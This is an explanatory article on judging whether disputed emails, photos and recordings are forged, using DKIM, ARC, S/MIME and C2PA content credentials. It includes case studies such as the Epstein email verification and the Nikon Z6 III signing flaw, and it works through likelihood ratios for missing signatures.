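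Terago's policy told receivers to reject fakes, but this gives an accuser little support for claiming that an email is real because it reached the inbox. The DMARC standard forbids receivers to reject a message solely because of the sender's policy, and it does not cover lookalike domains or misleading display names. The policy is also irrelevant to a file that somebody created on their own computer and never sent. Nor does a DMARC failure prove that a message is forged. Herr and Levine write that a failing message is "not necessarily associated" with the domain, because authorised mail can also fail.

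ARC (Authenticated Received Chain) is meant to preserve evidence that forwarding would otherwise destroy. Each participating server that handles a message records its authentication results and signs that record. If a mailing list then adds a footer and breaks the DKIM signature, a later reader can still see that the signature was valid when the message reached the list.

For a disputed email, the most useful ARC signature is often the one from the recipient's provider. It can show that the text has not changed since it arrived, which would answer an accusation that the recipient doctored it. But Adams and Levine explain that ARC does not identify who wrote a message, and that it can show that a server altered a message but not what changed. ARC records are only as trustworthy as the server that made them.

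### Signatures that belong to a person

Two older systems, S/MIME and OpenPGP, come closer to what Trivedi would have wanted. The sender's mail program normally signs the message with a key that belongs to the person or their mailbox, so the copy in the Sent folder is usually signed too. With S/MIME, an authority issues a certificate for the key. OpenPGP does not need an authority, but the recipient has to get a fingerprint of the sender's key some other way, such as from a business card or a phone call.

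These signatures help show who wrote an email but don't prove it. ProPublica describes them as proof that an email came from a computer belonging to the sender, but somebody else may have been using the computer. They also traditionally cover the body and attachments but not the header, so they may not help in a dispute over the subject line or the recipient.

Hardly anyone signs email with S/MIME or OpenPGP. *OIDC²* (2023), a paper proposing a simpler system, puts the share of signed emails at 2.8%, a figure from *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022), which examined an entire university's email over 27 years. The figure covers only one university, but it shows how little a missing signature normally means. At that rate, a missing signature raises a 50% probability of forgery to less than 51%.

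*OIDC²* blames the difficulty of managing keys. Users have to copy their private key securely to every device they send mail from, and recipients have to check whether the key has been revoked. Organisations with technical staff can do this work for their employees, and *SoK* (2018), a review of email security, found that S/MIME was used mainly inside companies and governments.

Öndarö, Kaspereit and colleagues (2025), in *S/MINE*, collected more than 41 million certificates from public address books, 38 million of them suitable for S/MIME. Many came from authorities that are not publicly trusted, so a stranger's mail program may warn that it does not recognise the signer. A certificate in an address book also does not show that its owner signs anything. The sender's actual habit is what counts for an accused person. An executive who has signed every email for years can argue with some force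 that an unsigned one is forged.

### What checks of leaked emails have found

DKIM's designers wanted to help mail servers filter out forged messages on arrival. But the signature stays in the message, so anyone who has the raw file and the matching public key can check it years later, even if the email was stolen. Journalists and researchers have used such checks mainly to authenticate leaked emails.

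In October 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Campaign figures suggested that some might be fake, and outside researchers found valid DKIM signatures on a number of them. In 2017 ProPublica received emails that Marc Kasowitz, one of Donald Trump's lawyers, had sent to a member of the public. Kasowitz's law firm did not use DKIM, but Google had added an ARC signature when the message reached the recipient's Gmail account, which showed that the forwarded file matched what the recipient had received. In 2022 two security experts examined a copy of the data from Hunter Biden's laptop for The Washington Post. Of about 129,000 emails, one expert verified 1,828 and the other nearly 22,000, and neither found clear evidence of tampering.

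All three efforts confirmed some of the mail, and none showed that a message was false. This is expected, because a DKIM pass can establish that a message is genuine in the relevant sense, but a failed check or a missing signature has several possible explanations.

In September 2025, Bloomberg News reported in *Takeaways From Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell’s Emails* (2025) that it had obtained more than 18,000 emails from Epstein's personal Yahoo account. They spanned 20 years, with the heaviest traffic between 2005 and 2008. In a separate account of its methods, Bloomberg News (2025) says it combined cryptographic checks, metadata analysis and comparison with outside sources, and that four independent experts reviewed the approach.

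The reporters focused their DKIM tests on messages from 2013 to 2022, when the signatures had become common. They rechecked these messages with dkimpy and validated roughly 45%. The share rose from about 20% in 2013 to nearly two thirds by 2020. In 55% of the validated messages, the signing domain aligned with the domain in the From line. The reporters inspected the other validated messages by hand and traced all of them to known mailing-list providers and similar services.

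Multiplying the two percentages shows that only about a quarter of the messages from those ten years had a valid signature from the domain in the sender's address. For the rest, an examiner would have had either no usable signature or one from a company that sends mail on behalf of others.

Bloomberg also looked at the check results that mail servers had recorded in the headers when the messages arrived. Roush (2025), in *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails*, quotes the reporters as finding that less than 1% of those checks had failed. A manual review of the failures found no sign of foul play. The failure rate doesn't conflict with the 45%, because it covers only emails whose headers recorded a result, as they were on the day they arrived. The 45% covers all messages from the period, including those that never had a signature and those whose signatures no longer verify.

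If 45% of genuine messages validate and no forgeries do, the formula for a missing signature gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8 for a message that does not validate, which raises a 50% probability of forgery to about 65%. The 20% and two-thirds rows of the earlier table roughly match the account's mail from 2013 and 2020. For mail from the account's busiest years, when few servers used DKIM, the probability would stay close to 50%. Bloomberg was therefore right to warn that a failed check "is not, by itself, evidence of fabrication".

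The team relied on other evidence for the older mail. It checked whether any message used a verification method that did not yet exist on the message's stated date, and found none. In spot checks, the header formats matched each provider's practice at the time. The reporters acknowledged that somebody could alter header data, but thought it would be difficult to produce so many consistent messages spanning two decades. That is a good argument for the archive as a whole but a weaker one for any single email, because one false message among 18,000 would barely affect the overall pattern. Someone who disowned an unsigned email from 2006 would still be entitled to have that message examined.

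Bloomberg concluded that its tests had strongly authenticated some of the emails, and it found no meaningful evidence of fakery. It also found evidence that some emails had been deleted. DKIM cannot reveal deletions because each signature covers only one message. An email's absence from the account is therefore weak evidence that it never existed.

### How much email carries a signature today

Coverage has improved since most of Epstein's emails were sent, but published figures vary widely because they count different things. The highest figures come from counting messages. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, processes email for its customers and publishes the results of its authentication checks. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 90.3% of the messages Cloudflare scanned in the third quarter of 2026 passed DKIM, up from 88.4% a year earlier,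 and that 89.3% passed DMARC.

If 90.3% of a sender's genuine emails had valid signatures and no forgeries did, a missing or invalid signature would have a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favor of forgery. But Cloudflare's 90.3% is an average over all senders, including spammers, who can sign their mail too. It also comes from checks made on arrival, before keys disappear and exports damage the files. Valid signatures were much less common in another Cloudflare sample. DMARCPulse's *Why half of emails fail DMARC* reports that 44% of the sample's 450 million emails lacked a valid DKIM signature, and argues that much of the mail that failed DMARC was legitimate.

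Counting domains gives even lower numbers, because millions of small domains that send very little email count as much as the few large providers that send much of the world's email. *A Large-scale and Longitudinal Measurement Study of DKIM Deployment* found DKIM on 28.1% of the million most popular domains. Such counts can miss domains that use DKIM because, as *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) explains, nobody can look up a domain's DKIM key without knowing its selector, which appears only in the headers of emails the domain has sent.

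DMARC records are easier to count, because they always have the same label in the DNS. Even so, the results depend heavily on which domains a survey includes. DMARCguard's *DMARC enforcement gap* compares its own scan with surveys by three email security companies, Red Sift, EasyDMARC and Valimail:

| Survey | Domains examined | Share with a DMARC record |
|---|---|---|
| Red Sift, December 2025 | 73.3 million from a broad web crawl | 14.9% |
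| DMARCguard, February 2026 | 5.5 million from a popularity ranking | 30.4% |
| EasyDMARC, about March 2026 | 1.8 million with the most traffic | 52.1% |
| Valimail, February 2026 | 7.2 million that the company tracks | 78% |

Many of these policies are set to take no action against mail that fails the check. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) reports that only 12.8% of the domains it scanned had a policy to quarantine or reject such mail. The trend is upwards, though, as *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* found valid DMARC records on only 4.6% of the top million domains in October 2017.

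These averages are no substitute for a sample of the sender's own mail. A personal message from Gmail will almost certainly arrive with a signature, but a message from a small firm that runs its own server may not. There are many such firms. A measurement published by the Internet Society found 36,455 mail server names among the top million domains that matched no known provider. The date of the email matters as much as the sender. *SoK* reported little use of DKIM as late as 2018, so a missing signature is weaker evidence of forgery in an older email.

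### The planned successor to DKIM

The IETF is working on a replacement for DKIM that would remove one of the main innocent reasons signature checks fail. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) proposes that every system that forwards a message should add its own signature and record how to reverse any change it makes. A mailing list that adds a footer would record how to remove it, so the recipient's software could restore the original text and check the first signature.

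This would make a failed check more informative for an accused person, because if genuine emails rarely failed, a failure would be harder to blame on a mailing list. Each signature would also record the sending and receiving addresses used for that stage of the delivery. If the wife in *Loh* had received a blind copy under such a system, the signature on her copy would have included her address. But the signing key would still belong to a domain, so a valid signature would not show who had used the account.

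DKIM2 is still a draft, which the IETF has not approved as a standard. The ninth revision appeared on November 1, 2026. DKIM2 would not help verify emails already sent.

Adams and Levine proposed in April 2026 that the IETF declare ARC "Historic" and discourage new use, because nobody had built a workable system for deciding which intermediaries to trust. Some members of the working group doubted the proposal. On the group's mailing list, Seth (2026) reported evidence of strong adoption, although the new DMARC standard says that ARC has not become widely used. Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026) reports that on November 14 the group's chair, Barry Leiba, proposed dropping Adams and Levine's draft and returning to the question once DKIM2 is finished. As of November 22, ARC still had experimental status. Adams and Levine's proposal would let receivers keep checking existing ARC signatures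 for forensic purposes, so an email like the one ProPublica received from Kasowitz's correspondent could be checked as long as Google's key was available.

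## Checking a disputed photo, video or recording

Mail servers sign email automatically, but most cameras and phones sign nothing. A photograph has a signature only if somebody took, made or edited it with a product that signs, and every later program kept the signature. Suppose a photograph circulates that seems to show a mayor accepting an envelope of cash, and the mayor says this never happened. An examiner will look in the file for a content credential. The credential may come close to proving the mayor right, or it may contain a camera maker's valid signature, which the mayor would then have to explain.

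### Making a credential

As C2PA defines it, a credential consists of statements called assertions, a claim that ties them together, and a signature over the claim. A camera that supports the standard builds one in four steps:

1. It writes the assertions. One of them must list actions, such as "created" or "edited". Others may give the time, the place and the camera model.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds it as another compulsory assertion, known as the hard binding.
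3. It gathers the assertions into the claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and attaches its certificate, which a checker can trace to a trust list. If the camera is online, it can also add a trusted timestamp.

If somebody edits a picture to put an envelope in the mayor's hand, the picture no longer matches its hash. Replacing the hash would break the signature, as it would in a DKIM-signed email.

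Honest editing changes the hash too. An editing program that supports the standard therefore makes a new credential for the edited file, lists the original as an "ingredient", and records whether the original's credential passed its checks. Brandon Epstein, in *C2PA and media authentication*, gives the example of a newspaper photograph of a protest, where a reader could see that someone had brightened the picture but had not added or removed any protesters.

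The reader has to rely on the editing program for an edited file's history, because the camera's signature matches only the unedited file. Apple (2026) argues that a compromise anywhere in C2PA's editing chain can undermine the record without viewers being able to detect it. Apple was introducing a rival system at the time, but the criticism follows from C2PA's design.

The signer is normally a product, not a person. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, reports that only hardware and software tools can now sign a credential. A publisher that wants its name on a picture adds a separate statement of identity, which it signs with a second certificate. According to the *Frequently-asked questions* of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes credentials, the displayed name is often that of whoever exported the file. The mayor could therefore learn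 from a phone's valid signature what kind of device took the picture, but not who was holding it.

### Reading the result

C2PA distinguishes three results. Each includes the ones above it.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | The credential follows the format, so a program can read it |
| Valid | The signature fits, the hash matches the file, and the certificate was good |
| Trusted | The certificate leads to an authority on the checker's trust list |

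None of these results depends on what the picture shows. IPTC notes that checkers don't test for AI, so an AI-generated picture of a mayor with six fingers could still come back as trusted.

A failed check can have an innocent cause, as it can with email. If a camera signs offline and nobody adds a timestamp before the camera's certificate expires, the credential stops being valid even though the picture is unchanged. Leica and Nikon cameras use older versions of the standard, so a current checker may not recognise the signer of a genuine photograph.

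### A fake with its generator's credential

A credential showing that an AI generator made the picture would help the mayor most. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all put credentials in their AI-generated content. A genuine photograph should almost never have a credential that describes the whole picture as AI-generated, so the likelihood ratio is very high.

The examiner has to read the list of actions to tell a generated picture from a retouched one. Samsung's Galaxy S25, for example, adds C2PA data when its owner edits a picture with AI. If the credential names a camera photograph as the parent and sharpening as the only edit, it hardly helps the mayor. If it lists no earlier photograph and records that a generator created the image, there is little doubt that the picture was generated. Some credentials may also include the prompt, which C2PA allows as a type of ingredient.

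The credential is strong evidence of fabrication if it is in the version the accuser first published, but weak evidence if it appears only in the mayor's copy, because the accuser can reply that the mayor's side added it.

Few forgers will knowingly leave in place a credential that exposes them. Brandon Epstein, a former police detective who now works for a maker of forensic software, writes that AI tools are currently the largest users of credentials. These credentials help when a creator wants to disclose the use of AI, but do little otherwise. Checking for them is most likely to catch someone who did not know the credential was there, or who passed off another person's openly labelled picture as real.

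### An altered copy of a signed original

Suppose instead that the forger started with a genuine photograph of the mayor shaking hands with a builder and painted in the envelope. The altered copy will usually fail the hash check or have no credential. The original shows the same handshake without the envelope and still has the camera's signature intact, which gives an editor a reason to prefer it to the altered copy.

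A camera's signature is more useful here than an editing program's, because an editing program signs altered and unaltered pictures alike. The examiner should look for the earliest signed version and check that any later credentials lead back to it.

Apple Reference Image keeps an original of this kind alongside the ordinary photograph. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that anything the owner removes from the ordinary version remains visible in the reference image. But the mayor did not take the handshake picture, so a reference image would be available only if the person who took it used this mode, kept the file and is willing to hand it over.

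People who appear in published news footage are in a better position. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, signs its daily news programme as a single video file. If someone doctors a clip from it, the person in the clip can point to the signed programme without having to find a stranger willing to help.

### A camera's signature on a false picture

The Content Authenticity Initiative acknowledges that if someone photographs an AI-generated image with a C2PA camera, the camera will sign the new photograph without flagging that its subject was AI-generated. The credential will record the device and time accurately, but it will not show that the camera photographed a picture on a screen.

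This is the worst result for the mayor, because many people will read "taken with a camera" as "this happened". The signature supports only the claim that a device with this key captured this pattern of light and that nobody has changed the file since. The mayor needs evidence about the scene itself, so an examiner could look for signs of a screen in the full-resolution file and ask the photographer for other shots from the same occasion. A fault can also make a camera sign a file it shouldn't. Nikon found such a fault in 2025 and revoked its cameras' certificates.

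Apple designed Reference Image to close some of these gaps. It works on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and the photographer has to choose it. The sensor restarts in a special mode and signs the raw pixels before the phone's operating system receives them, so malicious software on the phone can't substitute another image first. The phone's security chip signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom setting. When the owner wants a viewable picture, the phone sends this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, do the minimum processing and sign the result.

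The system also sets an earliest and a latest possible time of capture. The phone fetches a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. After the photographer takes a picture, the phone requests another. Apple guarantees that the capture took place between the two timestamps.

This could help the mayor a good deal. Suppose Apple's timestamps place the capture between 3:00 and 3:20 on a Tuesday afternoon, when two hundred people were watching the mayor open a school. The phone then cannot have been photographing the mayor with an envelope somewhere else, and the obvious explanation is that it photographed a screen or a print. An ordinary trusted timestamp would show only that the photo was taken by 3:20.

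Apple also runs a private AI model that scores whether the raw data looks physically right for its sensors, and it can revoke images from a sensor that drifts too far. Gregory, who has worked on trusted-camera tools at the human rights group WITNESS, notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether this analysis looks for photographs of screens, as some specialist camera apps have for a while. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem. Gregory still judges the design the most reliable yet for showing that a photo depicts reality, but it is strongest at protecting the image after light reaches the sensor, and a fake shown on a screen is introduced before then.

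### How credentials disappear

Most disputed pictures pass through several apps before an examiner sees them, and one app that doesn't support the standard is enough to break the credential's record of the file's history. A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't carry the original's credential. Social networks commonly show copies with a different size or quality, whose bytes no longer match the signed hash. C2PA says older platforms routinely remove or corrupt the credential. A newsroom can lose the credential on its own website if the publishing system makes separate versions for phones and large screens without signing each one. IPTC calls the data "removable by design" because many tools have legitimate reasons for deleting metadata.

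A platform may display information from a credential without keeping the credential in the file. TikTok checks uploads for credentials and adds a label if they declare AI content. LinkedIn puts a "cr" mark on pictures and videos with valid credentials, which lets users see who signed the credentials. A copy saved from either site may have lost this data. The mayor should ask for the file that the poster uploaded, and keep a record of any label on the post.

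### Recovering a lost credential

C2PA's remedy is to store a second copy of the credential online and find it using a watermark in the picture, a fingerprint of the picture, or both. C2PA calls these soft bindings.

With a watermark, software reads the hidden identifier and looks up the matching credential. With a fingerprint, nothing is embedded in the picture. Software computes the fingerprint from features of the image and searches stored fingerprints for a close match. Unlike the hash in the hard binding, these features survive resizing or compression. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, mentions recent experiments that recovered credentials even from printed pictures.

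Recovering a credential would help the mayor most if the envelope picture were an altered copy of the handshake photograph. A watermark that survived the alteration could lead to the original's credential, which would show the camera and date. But the online store doesn't have to hold the photograph itself. Unless the credential includes a thumbnail, the mayor may still have to find the original before anyone can see what changed.

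A match suggests that the copy in hand is related to a signed picture, but it does not authenticate the copy, because someone may have altered the part in dispute. C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches because they are approximate. Watermark matches need similar care because the TrustMark tests produced false alarms. A search will find nothing if nobody signed the original or stored its credential.

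### Which products sign

IPTC's list of public C2PA products, from July 2026, and Apple's announcement in September give this picture of the devices:

| Maker | Products |
|---|---|
| Leica and Nikon | High-end cameras, with older versions of C2PA |
| Canon | EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, with a system for news organisations |
| Sony | Alpha 1 and Alpha 9 III cameras, and the PXW-Z300 camcorder |
| Google | Pixel phones |
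| Samsung | Galaxy S25, for pictures edited with AI |
| Apple | iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, with Apple's own system |

These are mostly professional cameras and recent phones. Many disputed pictures come from bystanders, and Brandon Epstein observes that a feature the user has to switch on first is hard to use in a critical incident.

Support for video is further behind. The Japanese journalist Nobuyoshi Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, describes Sony's 2025 camcorder as the first to support C2PA. Adobe Premiere can handle signed video, but the specialist programs that newsrooms use for editing can't. IPTC knew of successful demonstrations for live streams but no working service.

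Sound recordings have the least protection. The C2PA format covers audio files, but IPTC's list includes no voice recorder or phone-call app that signs what it records. A disputed recording of a secretly taped conversation is therefore unlikely to carry a credential from the device that made it, whether or not it is genuine.

AI companies have moved faster than most device makers to label their output. Besides the four generators that sign, Apple planned to mark its generative images with SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026). Apple has chosen a watermark for synthetic pictures and sensor signatures for real ones, so a C2PA checker alone could miss both.

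### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, goes further by also covering platforms and cameras. The dates below come from the EU act as adopted and the amended California act.

| Date | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Providers of generative AI in the EU | Mark AI output so that software can detect it |
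| August 2, 2026 | Large AI providers in California | Embed hidden disclosures and offer a detection tool |
| January 1, 2027 | Large online platforms in California | Show provenance data and not knowingly strip it |
| January 1, 2028 | Makers of new cameras and phones for sale in California | Embed provenance data by default |

The European Commission later proposed giving generators already on the market more time to comply, so an investigator should check which date applied to the generator involved. Neither law requires people to use C2PA for every photo they take, and a forger can use a tool whose maker ignores both laws.

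In the mayor's case, requiring AI providers to mark their output makes a fake more likely to be detected, but it does not increase the share of genuine photographs that carry credentials. California's rules for platforms and cameras would increase that share, but they take effect in 2027 and 2028 and do not apply to older devices.

### A picture with no credential

In the mayor's case, the file most likely contains no credential. Suppose, generously, that 5% of genuine photographs get a credential at capture and that half of those credentials survive until an examiner sees the file. Only 2.5% of genuine photographs would then reach the examiner with a credential. Even if no fake had one, a missing credential would raise a 50% probability of forgery to only 50.6%.

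The absence of a credential could even count slightly against the mayor. If 20% of fakes still had their generator's credential when they reached the examiner, while 2.5% of genuine photographs had any credential, its absence would lower a 50% probability of forgery to 45%. These figures are only illustrations, but a shift in that direction is plausible while generators sign more consistently than cameras do. An accuser who argues that the picture must be real because it has no AI label therefore has some evidence, but it is weak because credentials are so easily lost.

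The organisations that promote credentials disagree about what readers should conclude when one is missing. The Content Authenticity Initiative compares a picture without a credential to a cereal box without a nutrition label, where the buyer doesn't know what is inside. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. NSA and its partners say that it should not automatically lower trust, since people may withhold the information for privacy or lack the technology, but they expect the public to grow suspicious of unsigned content as signing spreads. For an arbitrary picture in 2026, the cereal comparison is right, because far too few ordinary photographs carry credentials for IPTC's hope to be realised yet.

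A single source can benefit much sooner if it consistently signs its own media. NSA and its partners argue that others will then find it harder to pass off a fake as that source's work. Broadcasters have taken an interest for this reason, since forgers often use their logos. In April 2022 a video with the BBC's logo and watermark falsely reported that Ukraine was responsible for a missile attack that killed 57 people at a station in Donbas. Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, told IBC, a broadcasting industry organisation, that "the only thing we could do was tweet denials".

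Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, introduced a test version of content credentials with the BBC's support in 2026. It wants audiences to be able to quickly tell its own work from synthetic material, now that AI can produce realistic images and manipulated content is used to spread disinformation in the war. In Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology*, Suspilne's Kyrylo Lesin gives a similar explanation, describing aggressive disinformation campaigns, particularly since Russia's invasion. The project is still small. It began with photographs, leaving audio and video for later, and its grant paid for two cameras that sign the photos they take.

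If Suspilne eventually signed 99% of the pictures on its website, an unsigned picture that somebody claimed to have downloaded directly from there would have a 99% probability of being forged, starting from even odds. If the picture instead turned up on a messaging app where only one copy in ten keeps its credential, 9.9% of genuine copies would carry one and the probability would fall to 53%, even though Suspilne signed the same share of its pictures. In that case, Suspilne would do better to search its archive for the picture.

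One of the tasks Kodera lists for broadcasters is measuring how many credentials survive the newsroom's own workflow. Someone disowning a picture needs that figure for the entire route from the camera to the examiner.

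## What security tests of content credentials have found

Even when a credential survives from the camera to the examiner, the check on it can give the wrong answer. Researchers who tested checkers in 2025 and 2026 found some that approved an AI-generated picture as a camera photograph and others that rejected a genuine, unaltered file. Either mistake could hurt the mayor. An accuser could produce a fake envelope picture with a camera maker's signature, or the original handshake photograph could fail its check when the mayor needs it.

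### Five security goals

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which covered version 2.2 of C2PA's specification, a selection of checking programs, and C2PA's scheme for certifying products. Nine of the eleven researchers were at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, one was at the firm Hacker Factor, and one was at the US National Security Agency. A summary they published in April 2026 extends the conclusions to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

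The work included the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In such an analysis, researchers write a protocol as precise rules, and software (here, CPSA) works through the ways an exchange could unfold while an attacker interferes. If the camera and the checker can both follow the rules and still get different dates for the same picture, the fault is in the rules, and careful programming alone won't fix it.

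C2PA claims two security goals. The researchers added three more that they think any such system needs.

| Goal | Set by | Problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers detect changes to the credential | C2PA | Compromised certificates still pass |
| Checkers detect changes to the signed parts of the file | C2PA | Compromised certificates still pass |
| Camera and checker agree on the timestamp | Researchers | An attacker can replace the timestamp unnoticed |
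| Checkers agree with one another | Researchers | One file gets contradictory results |
| Checkers detect a change to any part of the file | Researchers | Some parts have no protection |

Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that the system met none of the five goals. But it fails C2PA's own two goals mainly when someone other than the rightful holder can use a signing key and the checker accepts the certificate even though the authority has revoked it. If a forger without such a key paints an envelope into the signed part of a photograph, the photograph will still fail validation.

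### Dates and places that someone can change

A trusted timestamp covers the camera's signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Researchers replaced the date on a signed image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's checker displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original.

Suppose a photographer signed the handshake picture in March and the envelope picture appeared in May. If somebody replaces the March timestamp with one from June, the accuser can argue that the mayor's friends made the handshake picture afterwards. A June timestamp from an honest timestamping authority would still confirm that the signature existed by June, but it wouldn't show that the original came first.

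Location is easier to falsify. C2PA lets a signer leave parts of a file outside the signature, partly so that people can remove private details later, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location unsigned. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and a certified checker, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false one without a warning. A valid Pixel credential therefore wouldn't confirm that the mayor was outside the builder's office when the envelope picture was taken. Email has a similar weakness in DKIM's length tag, which can leave the end of a message unsigned.

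*How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) includes a Pixel picture that displays the winning EuroMillions numbers for August 28, 2026. Its credential passes the check and has a trusted timestamp from hours before the draw. This result depended entirely on parts of the file that the signature did not cover. Buchanan assumed that the timestamping authority had worked properly, and deliberately made the picture look edited.

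This finding is more serious than the false location because the visible picture is false. It also makes the timestamp less reliable as the latest date the picture could have been made, since a timestamp applies only to what the signature covers. An examiner should therefore check which parts of a file the signature leaves out before saying that the picture hasn't changed since signing.

### The Nikon Z6 III

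On August 27, 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Nikon said it wanted to protect people in the imaging industry from harm caused by falsified pictures. One week later, the fan site Nikon Rumors published *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), in which the photographer Adam Horshack reported a serious flaw in the signing feature.

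Horshack first got the camera to sign a picture from a second Z6 III that had no signing certificate. Later in September, the camera signed an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, and an online checker validated the result. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), this was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. An examiner would therefore find none of the traces that photographing a screen leaves.

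Nikon confirmed the fault on September 4 and suspended the service the next day. This stopped new users from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon then emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that their pictures' credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance" (Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the full email). This applied to genuine photographs too, because nobody could tell from the signature alone which pictures had been made by exploiting the flaw.

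Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, which conflicts with Nikon's notice. PetaPixel reported on September 22 that Nikon had emailed the notice late the previous week. By then, Horshack's pictures already failed checks for revoked certificates.

Most checkers did not test whether a certificate had been revoked. Revoking a certificate hides a picture's provenance information only if the checking program tests for revocation, although Nikon's manual tells photographers that nobody can view the information once they revoke the certificate. More than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Golaszewski and colleagues put the AI picture through two certified checkers. Adobe's Inspect reported a valid signature and Verifieddit an invalid one, and neither mentioned the revocation.

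C2PA made the revocation check optional out of concern for privacy. It allows only online queries about individual certificates, and each query can reveal to the certificate authority what somebody is checking. The concern is reasonable, since NCC Group's *privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* describes research by Jacobo Castellanos on the surveillance risks that C2PA may create for journalists, activists and displaced people. But Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a downloadable list of all revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, would protect privacy better, because checking the list wouldn't reveal which picture was being checked.

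If the accuser's envelope picture came from a Z6 III in those weeks, the mayor could cite Nikon's notice to challenge a "valid" result. But if the handshake picture that helps the mayor came from the same kind of camera, its signature would be worthless as evidence too, and the photographer would have to vouch for it in some other way. In either case, the examiner should turn on the revocation check or ask the certificate's issuer, rather than rely on one program's result.

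Nikon's service was still off a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). The Z6III's next firmware update came in October 2026. The list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) covers lenses, menus and exposure faults but does not mention credentials.

### A fake from the highest-rated camera app

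Nikon's flaw affected one camera model soon after its launch. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, targeted Google's Pixel Camera app, which has Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating in C2PA's certification scheme. In August 2026 Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that passes the check as an unedited photograph from that app, and a video that YouTube labels as captured with a camera.

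A forger needs full control of an Android phone to do this. Buchanan wrote that tools giving ordinary users that control over fully updated Pixels were already circulating, and that Google can't realistically fix the underlying weakness in phones people already own. Nikon had to cancel only nine days' worth of certificates, but cancelling the Pixel certificates would discredit genuine photographs from far more devices.

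Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA certified products largely on what their makers reported, without examining the source code or testing how the products worked. They also found that the scheme set no security requirements for programs that check credentials. A judge who hears that a "conforming" program approved a picture therefore learns little about how thorough the check was.

How much this should worry the mayor depends on how many fakes have a valid camera signature. Suppose, as before, that 2.5% of genuine photographs reach an examiner with a credential. If no fakes have a camera's signature, a signed picture is certainly genuine. If one fake in 200 has one, the likelihood ratio of a valid signature is 0.5% divided by 2.5%, or 0.2. Starting from even odds, a signed picture then has a 17% chance of being fake. At one fake in 40, the signature is no evidence. Nobody has measured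 the real share, but because so few genuine photographs are signed, even a small share of signed fakes would make a camera's signature weak evidence against someone who denies the scene.

### Credentials that stop validating

A genuine image can stop passing a content credentials check without any attack. One image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025. A year later, the unchanged file failed in both the Content Authenticity Initiative's checker and Adobe's. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and report that some credentials lasted only months.

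C2PA was also replacing its list of accepted signers at the time and planned to freeze the old list on January 1, 2026. IPTC (2025) reported that existing certificates would stay valid, so the freeze alone should not have caused a failure.

US federal law requires some records to be kept longer than this. Golaszewski and colleagues cite requirements of 22 months for election records and about two years for certain financial records and political advertisements. Lawsuits often take longer. If the mayor's lawyer produces the handshake photograph three years after the event and the check fails, the accuser will probably call the photograph a fake. The examiner should find out whether the hash failed to match or the certificate had expired. Only a hash mismatch means that the file differs from what the camera signed. An expired certificate is not a sign of forgery, and neither is a DKIM key that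 a domain has stopped publishing.

### Which combinations Microsoft trusts

Since any one signal can fail, it seems sensible to combine several. Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, tested that idea on paper in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), which is dated January and was released in February. The study imagined a picture with an attached credential, plus a watermark and a fingerprint that each lead to a stored copy of the credential. It then listed what a checker might find after various attacks and errors.

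The list has 60 combinations. Grouping them by what the checker finds gives this picture:

| What the checker finds | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attached credential is valid and matches the file | 16 | High |
| The attached credential is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored one that does | 4 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored credential that doesn't match the file | 10 | Low |
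| At best, a fingerprint match | 30 | Lowest or none |

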